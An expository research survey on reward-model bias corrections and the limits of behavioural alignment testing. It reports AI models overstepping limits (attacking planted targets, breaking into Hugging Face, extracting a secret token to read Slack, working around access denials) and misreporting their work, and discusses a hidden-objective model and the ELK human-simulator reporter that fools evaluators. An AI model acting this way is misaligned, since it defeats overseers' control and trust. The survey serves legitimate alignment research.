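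In the vowel experiment, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the single-rewrite and naive estimates moved further from zero. The naive estimate compares the average scores of reviews with and without the attribute. Reber and colleagues also used a sentiment classifier as a stand-in for a reward model, since its score should depend little on length. As they increased the share of positive reviews among the longer ones, the naive estimate shifted sharply, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and RATE's did not move.

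The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness on several leading reward models of the time. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artifact of naive evaluation. NCSOFT designed one of the models to correct the biases of another, including its length bias. The improvement was smaller by RATE's estimate than it first appeared, and the correction may have led the model to penalise complexity.

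RATE measures one named attribute at a time, so even with better estimates, researchers still have to choose which attributes to test. Reber and colleagues also acknowledge that deciding whether the rewrites are good enough remains subjective.

### Restricting the edits with rules

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed substitutions and rules, rather than free rewriting, to change surface properties of the answer that people preferred, such as formatting, wordiness, tone and stock phrases. It keeps an edited version only if that version stays close enough to the original and, for mathematics and code, preserves structured elements such as numbers.

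These checks reduce accidental changes but do not show that the edited text kept its label. Replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" is a small change that can make a correct answer wrong, and deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving every number in place. Liu and colleagues concede that some edits may remove useful information or leave part of the surface feature behind.

They use the edits during training to find pairs whose ranking depends on presentation. Suppose the preferred answer is the padded "Canberra" from the table, at 2.9, and the rejected one is the decorated "Sydney", at 2.5. The preferred answer leads by 0.4. Removing the padding lowers its score to 2.0, so it now trails by 0.5. The lead has shifted by 0.9 and the preference has flipped. For each pair, DynaCF computes

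sensitivity = average shift + μ × share of edits that flip the preference

weight = the larger of 0.1 and (1 − sensitivity)

where μ sets how much flips count. This pair's weight falls to the minimum of 0.1, so it hardly affects training. DynaCF does not add the shortened answer as a new example, so most of what the pair could have taught about truth is lost too. A pair for which no edit passes the checks gets a sensitivity of zero and keeps its full weight, as if it had passed the test.

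Liu and colleagues tested two reward models on RM-Bench, whose hard items pair a better answer with a worse one that is more attractive in length or formatting. Accuracy on these items rose from 41.3 to 50.0 percent for the smaller model and from 49.8 to 54.4 percent for the larger, with almost no change on easy items. Guessing gives 50 percent, so the smaller model was no longer misled by style overall but still did no better than chance. Calculating the sensitivities only once, before training, lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 38.5 percent, presumably because it had not yet learned the shortcuts that the edits were meant to reveal.

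DynaCF's edits target surface features including the length and formatting differences in RM-Bench. The study also reports gains on two broader benchmarks, but neither isolates a surface feature that the edits leave out. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against the reward models.

### Robustness without a list of surface features

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to do without such a list. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to name the qualities that should make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The language model then rewrites existing answers to make one quality at a time better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

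Crome also takes pairs of answers, matches each pair with an unrelated question, and labels the two answers as a tie. If the question is how to boil an egg, the long "Canberra" answer and the short "Sydney" answer are equally useless, so the reward model should not prefer either for its length, tone or layout, and the developer does not have to name those features.

But the ties constrain only the scores of off-topic answers. A reward model could give every irrelevant answer the same low score and score relevant ones by truth plus length. It would satisfy all the ties and still rank the better and worse versions correctly whenever their lengths were similar. Whether training produces this rule is an empirical question, and Crome's results are encouraging. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, rose by up to 5.4 percent, with gains of up to 13.2 percent on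 safety and 7.2 percent on reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues also report better results on reWordBench, which applies changes that preserve meaning.

Of these tests, reWordBench comes closest to checking features that Crome was not told about, although it covers only the changes its designers thought of. In their survey of such methods, Lamparth and colleagues found that Crome had checked length and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on edited pairs. In the answers that the reward model led to, Crome had measured only task performance, average length, which fell slightly, and refusals of harmless requests, which rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

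Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, divides the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts, and only the "causal" part can affect the score. A second network learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training alters the representation to make that prediction fail. This is meant to keep features like length in the part that cannot affect the score.

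It is not obvious why this should work for a feature that predicts the preferences in the training data. If people usually preferred longer answers, length helps the second network, so this part of the training favors removing length from the non-causal part but provides no incentive to remove it from the causal part. Another term in the training limits how much information the causal part can hold, which may exclude weaker clues. Yang and colleagues do report lower sensitivity to length and sycophancy, but they describe both as known spurious attributes, so these tests don't show how CausalRM handles an attribute nobody has named.

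### Correcting one bias can make another worse

Lamparth and colleagues argue that a successful correction can also cause harm. If developers remove one surface feature from the score, the policy may use another feature more if the reward model still overrates it. They call this reward bias substitution.

Here is a small example based on the kind of model used in the proofs. Suppose a reward model's score is length plus confidence. In the starting policy's answers, length and confidence are normally distributed, each with variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. With β = 1, training raises average confidence by 1 + ρ. If the developers remove length from the score, training raises average confidence by 1.

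| Correlation of length and confidence in the starting policy | Rise in confidence, length rewarded | Rise in confidence, length removed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The score gives confidence the same weight in every cell. In the top row, long answers tend to be hesitant, so rewarding length limits the rise in confidence, and removing that reward doubles the rise. This row may be the realistic one, because models often write more when they are unsure and hedge.

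The rows differ only in the starting policy, so no test of the reward model on a fixed set of answers can tell them apart. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally. The same correction to the same reward model can succeed cleanly, succeed while strengthening another bias, do harm by strengthening another bias, or do harm by overcorrecting. All four cases can give identical results on a fixed test set, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer.

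To look for substitution in practice, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The table gives averages over four runs at each setting.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
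| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Share of right answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The policy trained with the largest penalty gave shorter, more confident answers and was much less accurate on open questions. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty is the likely cause. The policy's 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy is wide (0.29 to 0.52), but it lies below the range of 0.53 to 0.58 for the runs without a penalty.

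The evidence that optimisation pressure moved to confidence is weaker. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so something else could have caused most of the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the reward model relied more on confidence. They also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

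They then re-examined two published corrections for length bias on five reward models, using best-of-64. One, a calibration method, fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across all answers to a set of general prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-64 only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The smallest of the three Skywork reward models in the test went from slightly favouring longer answers (0.088) to favouring shorter ones more strongly (−0.228). On math problems, the share of one model's choices that were correct fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

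The other correction removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation. It weakened the within-prompt correlation on the general prompts in all five models and improved the chosen answers in four. Three of its inventors also co-wrote *Reward Bias Substitution*. Neither re-test measured other surface features, so overcorrection instead of substitution could have caused any worsening in the answers.

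Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. Quality fell in at least one setting in five of them, counting the survey's own re-tests. Twelve others reported better answers from the policy but did not adequately check for side effects on other features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the effect on quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence.

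### Biases found in leading reward models

Substitution requires a reward model that overrates several features at once, and Lamparth and colleagues cite recent studies that found this in leading models. They report that Fein and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another* (2026), found biases towards an answer's position and towards the style of particular language models. Some reward models also scored a hesitant correct answer below a confident wrong one. In some recent models, strong corrections for length had reversed the length bias and made the preferred answers less accurate.

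In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian and colleagues found that reward models with similar benchmark scores could differ systematically in the values they favoured. They traced these differences to the language models that the reward models were built from.

An audit by Wang and colleagues (2026) is the closest to an edit test. It examined the same Skywork reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used for training. The auditors rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with the judgments of a strong language model. Of 17 candidate attributes, the reward model favoured 10 that the judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. The judge may have its own biases, but few people would consider triple spaces a sign of quality.

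### Underdetermination or an effect of optimisation

The Wang audit bears on the underdetermination argument because it found a preference for triple spaces in a leading reward model. Hardly any tester would have listed this preference as a rival, so the finding is a reason to give the catch-all a substantial probability. Lamparth and colleagues themselves note that human choices leave the reward underdetermined.

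Substitution is a separate effect. In the example with length and confidence, the tester knows exactly which rule the reward model follows but still cannot predict how confident the policy will become without knowing how the policy's answers vary at the start of training. Wang and colleagues caution that a trained policy need not pick up every bias in its reward model, so a policy that does not exploit a bias is weak evidence that the reward model lacks it.

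The two problems are still connected, because the policy can exploit confidence only if the reward model scores confident answers higher than they deserve. If a reward model passes every length test but later turns out to reward confidence, it was already following a rival concept that those tests hadn't ruled out. Training a policy against it can reveal that rival by producing many of the answers the reward model misjudges.

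The list of rivals also matters for detecting substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that an evaluator can distinguish the four outcomes by measuring the policy's answers before and after the correction, if it has the true quality of the answers and a complete list of the spurious features. With a shorter list, they say, one can claim only "no substitution within the measured panel". In their own training runs, the largest penalty would have looked like a clean success if they had measured only length, sycophancy and multiple-choice accuracy.

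## What a passed battery can support in a case for alignment

Lamparth and colleagues would let a developer claim that there were no side effects only for the features it measured. Developers who release a language model usually want to make the broader claim that it is aligned, meaning that it does what its designers and users intend, including in untested situations. Some set this out in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Behavioural tests provide much of the evidence.

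A misaligned model could pass those tests for several reasons. The developer may never have thought of the rule the model follows, as with the reward model that favoured triple spaces. Or the developer may know about that rule but have no test with a trustworthy label that distinguishes it from the intended concept. The model may also respond to signs that it is being tested, so that its answers in a battery differ from its answers in use.

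Better lists of rival rules help only when the problem is a rule nobody has thought of, not when it is a known rival that nobody can test for.

### A known rival that no labelled test exposes

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe such a rival in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that operates a high-security building to protect a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some videos might look good only because the actions interfere with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake.

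The predictor must in some sense represent the interference, or it could not forecast the video correctly. So the designers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator puts what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator infers what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe, and reports that. The table shows how each would answer the question about the diamond.

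| Situation | Can evaluators label it? | Correct answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | yes | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it after tampering clumsily with the camera | yes | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it after tampering that no viewer could notice | no | no | no | **yes** |

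Let j(x) be the answer an evaluator would believe in situation x. On every item that evaluators label correctly by looking at the evidence, j(x) = f\*(x), so the human simulator passes any battery of such items, however large. If the evaluators are fooled and record what they believe, the human simulator's answer matches the label and the direct translator's does not. Christiano and colleagues point out that training would then favour the human simulator.

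The same difficulty applies to reward models, because their training data record which answers people thought were better. A scorer that follows the rule "accept if a careful reader would believe the claim" passes the whole Canberra battery. To distinguish this rule from f\*, the tester needs false claims that careful readers believe.

Testers can make some of these cases themselves. For example, a tester could invent a convincing source, write a false claim that relies on it, and see whether the scorer accepts the claim. The tester knows the claim is false because they staged the deception. This would expose a scorer that predicts what an ordinary reader believes, but not one that predicts what the tester believes. Staging gives people more cases they can label, but it can't produce cases in which the tester would be fooled too. Christiano and colleagues similarly think that more cameras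 and more attentive evaluators are worth having, but that a capable enough system might find plans that get past all of them.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* does not claim that training will produce the human simulator. Direct translation may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer, and the paper says it isn't obvious which of the two training would find. Its goal is a training method that works even in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a method. A developer deciding whether to use a system also needs to know how likely the counterexample is. The paper's argument doesn't provide that probability, but it does show that more labelled tests of the same kind won't provide it either.

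### What the non-identifiability theorem proves

The preprint *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a general version of the problem. An evaluation regime E is a finite test procedure that can produce a finite set of interactions H_E, a subset of all possible interactions H. A hypothesis θ specifies how the model behaves in every possible interaction, so it gives a probability P_θ(D) to each set of results D that the test might yield. The definition uses probabilities because a language model's output is partly random, so the same model can pass an item once and fail it the next time.

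Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are behaviourally equivalent under E if

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible set of results D.

A hypothesis is verifiable under E if no other hypothesis is behaviourally equivalent to it.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour only on the finite set H_E.
- Some of the hypotheses under consideration let behaviour depend on information correlated with the test.
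- At least two hypotheses agree on all of H_E but differ somewhere outside it.

It concludes that no test limited to E can tell those two hypotheses apart. This follows because the probability of any record of an interaction combines the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs with those of the model's responses. Each response has the same probability under both hypotheses, so each record does too. Repeating the test does not help, because any set of results also has the same probability under both.

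Most of this conclusion is already in the last assumption, because a test cannot separate two hypotheses that agree on everything it can observe. The conclusion depends on whether such a pair exists. Santos-Grueiro writes that its existence follows directly from evaluation being finite, provided nothing else fixes how the model behaves outside the tests.

That condition is essential, because a short battery can identify a model's rule if the possible rules are limited enough, as with the parity rules. A finite battery fails to identify the rule only when the hypothesis class contains other rules that agree with f\* on the tests. It is reasonable to assume this for language models, since nobody has shown that training restricts them to a small class of rules.

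By contrast, the proof doesn't need the assumption about information correlated with the test, because the two hypotheses would give every record the same probability without it. The theorem therefore just extends the earlier argument about surviving rivals to models whose behaviour is partly random. The assumption would matter if a battery covered every possible interaction, because a model might still respond differently to the same interaction in use. The theorem doesn't address that case, since its two hypotheses differ only on untested interactions.

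The definition of verifiability also requires more than a developer may need. Suppose a developer wants to know only whether a model will delete files without approval. If every surviving hypothesis that deserves any belief predicts that it won't, the tests have answered the question, even if they haven't narrowed the hypotheses to one. The developer still has to justify dismissing the other survivors, which again depends on how much probability to give them.

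Santos-Grueiro also derives a more encouraging result. Suppose a given input is equally likely to come from a test or from real use. Let I be the amount of information, in nats, that the model's input carries about which of the two it is. Let V be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. Then

V ≤ √(2I).

If I is 0.005, for example, no kind of action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in real use than in testing. This gives developers a reason to build tests from real tasks. But the bound is loose for rare, serious failures, because an action with zero probability in the tests could still have a probability of 10 percent in use. Once I reaches 0.5, the bound allows V to be as high as 1 and so rules nothing out. The input includes the task itself, so the result does not help with a battery of artificial puzzles that look nothing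 like real work.

### When a failed test decides something

None of this limits what a developer can learn from a failure. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back and did not always disclose accurately what it had done. It also performed worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original news report did not identify, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

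A model that exceeds its authority in even one correctly labelled test does not always stay within its authority. OpenAI could draw that conclusion from these results without an opinion about unlisted rivals. The results also show why developers should report different kinds of behaviour separately. The new model was less likely to stop before finishing a task, so a score that combined persistence with restraint might have hidden the decline in restraint.

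The failures did not show what had caused the regression. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause while it continued to refine the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The failures also did not establish how much misbehaviour is too much. In November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

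In the new model's system card, a document that describes its tests and safeguards, OpenAI reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the relevant passages in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Honest reporting was one of the areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short, so a decline in one aspect of it evidently did not block a release. OpenAI had to judge how serious each failure was, because the test scores alone could not determine that.

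A pass can be as consequential as a failure. If GPT-6.1 Astra had met OpenAI's standard, the company would presumably have released it in October as planned. So what a pass supports matters even to a developer who never intended to certify anything.

### What repeated passes add

Passes from several independent testers are better evidence than repeated passes on one battery. If each battery has an even chance of exposing any given rival, independently of the other batteries, an eighth of the rivals would remain after three batteries. If a tenth of the rivals instead fall into a blind spot that all the testers share, the fraction remaining after k batteries is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^k.

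| Batteries passed | Rivals remaining, no shared blind spot | Rivals remaining, a tenth in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |

The numbers are only an illustration, but in both columns the first few batteries rule out a great deal. In the second column, further batteries soon stop helping. The human simulator falls into a shared blind spot, because evaluators who see the same evidence and believe the same thing would all miss it. Testers with different methods and different access to the model should share fewer blind spots than teams that copy each other's tests.

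Results for GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice of test can matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether its models would attack targets outside their assignment. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave the models very hard security problems and planted easier targets in the surrounding test equipment. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on these targets in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest effort setting, while Astra never attacked them.

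In its own simulations, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other systems depend on (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). This does not contradict OpenAI's result, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. But someone who knew only OpenAI's result would probably have expected the opposite.

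Results can also differ between tests that look very similar. After training Astra, OpenAI built two tests of how the model responds to obstacles in office work. In one, an automatic reviewer had just refused permission for an action, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal. In the other, the obstacle came from the working environment, such as an error message denying access. Astra looked for a way around it in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for Sol. The intended rule in both tests is to respect the restriction, but Astra would have received a perfect score on a battery that included only the first.

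OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that it cannot put a model in every situation, so it combines fixed tests with observations from training and real use, and with AI agents that search for failures. These agents change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials and making up replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI plans to make such searches a core source of evidence for its safety cases. They address rivals that no person has thought of, although someone still has to recognise a failure when the agents find one.

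OpenAI also compared how often models respect warnings in a test and in production. Some models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, so the test overstated their failure rate. Still, models that did better on the test tended to do better in production. If this holds more widely, test scores are useful for judging which of two models is safer, even when they don't accurately predict how often either will fail.

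### What training data and internals can add

Evidence other than behaviour may expose rivals that tests miss. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things its training had never rewarded. For instance, it had come to believe that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. Four teams, who did not know about the objective or the training, then looked for worrying behaviour and its causes. The three teams that had the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find it.

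The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, probing the model's behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features that people can try to interpret.

This is good evidence that extra access can help, but weaker evidence about which kind matters. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, and with only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also explain the result. The training data also included texts about the reward models' supposed errors, so searching it could lead an auditor almost directly to the objective. A rival that arises from a gap in the data, like the Canberra scorer's shortage of long, confident false answers, leaves no such text to find, so an auditor would have to notice that something was missing.

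Training data cannot show which rule a model learned. Srikanth and Rudinger found that a model trained on data full of shortcuts still mostly used the premise. Training data are therefore most useful for suggesting rival rules to test.

A model's internals could in principle show which rule it follows. Its weights, together with the program that runs them, determine its response to every input, including untested ones. If a scorer is a weighted sum of features and length has a weight of zero, reading the weights is enough to prove that length has no effect. Two scorers that agree on every test but follow different rules must differ in their weights or in the program that runs them.

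Large networks are hard to interpret because their weights are not labeled. To find where a model represents truth, researchers might look for a pattern of internal activity that matches the truth on examples with known answers. But a pattern representing what a person would believe matches those examples just as well, so a tester can mistake one for the other. Santos-Grueiro likewise regards it as an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment and not to a superficial rule of thumb.

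The Alignment Research Center encountered this problem when it offered prizes for ways to train an honest reporter. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers respond to the predictor's internal state. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions, so its answer should stay the same if the internal state changes but the video does not.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video, and then describe it. Its answers would change with the internal state, as the designers wanted, but they would not reveal what the predictor had inferred. If the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, this reporter is too.

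Checks on internals can also leave some rivals in place, but they are still worth making because they can rule out some that behavioural tests do not. For example, the plain human simulator passes every labelled test but would do badly on the check for sensitivity to the internal state.

### How developers word their conclusions

Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI revised the card's alignment section to explain the limits of the tests. OpenAI now writes that observing no failures in the tests of whether Astra obeys restrictions "does not establish that the model will respect every restriction in other settings". It adds a similar caution about the test with planted targets, because that test involved only two planted services and unusually hard problems.

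OpenAI makes broader claims elsewhere. The card's overview describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra "our most aligned model" and says users can delegate tasks with greater confidence in its judgement. OpenAI bases this partly on a test in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did.

A review of the card, *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, strongly objects to drawing qualitative conclusions about alignment from quantitative tests on everyday tasks. The objection is fair about alignment in general, but the counts support a narrower comparison between Astra and Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own past work and simulated how each model would continue them. An automatic monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If the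 two models were equally likely to be flagged and the flags were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

The comparison covers one company's tasks and only the misbehaviour that its monitor can detect. OpenAI treats the result mainly as a signal about risk inside the company, since outside users give the model different work. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, an exception that the total doesn't show.

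The test with the planted targets, which Astra passed without a single failure, supports a claim such as this one:

> On this set of very hard security problems, without production safeguards, GPT-6 Astra did not attack the planted targets in any run, while GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest effort setting.

With a sampling bound, OpenAI could extend the claim to further problems selected in the same way. The test does not support this claim:

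> GPT-6 Astra has learned to stay within its authority.

OpenAI's other results show that the second claim is false. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service without explicit permission and used it to read Slack messages. If OpenAI had run only the test with the planted targets, it would have found no evidence against the claim.
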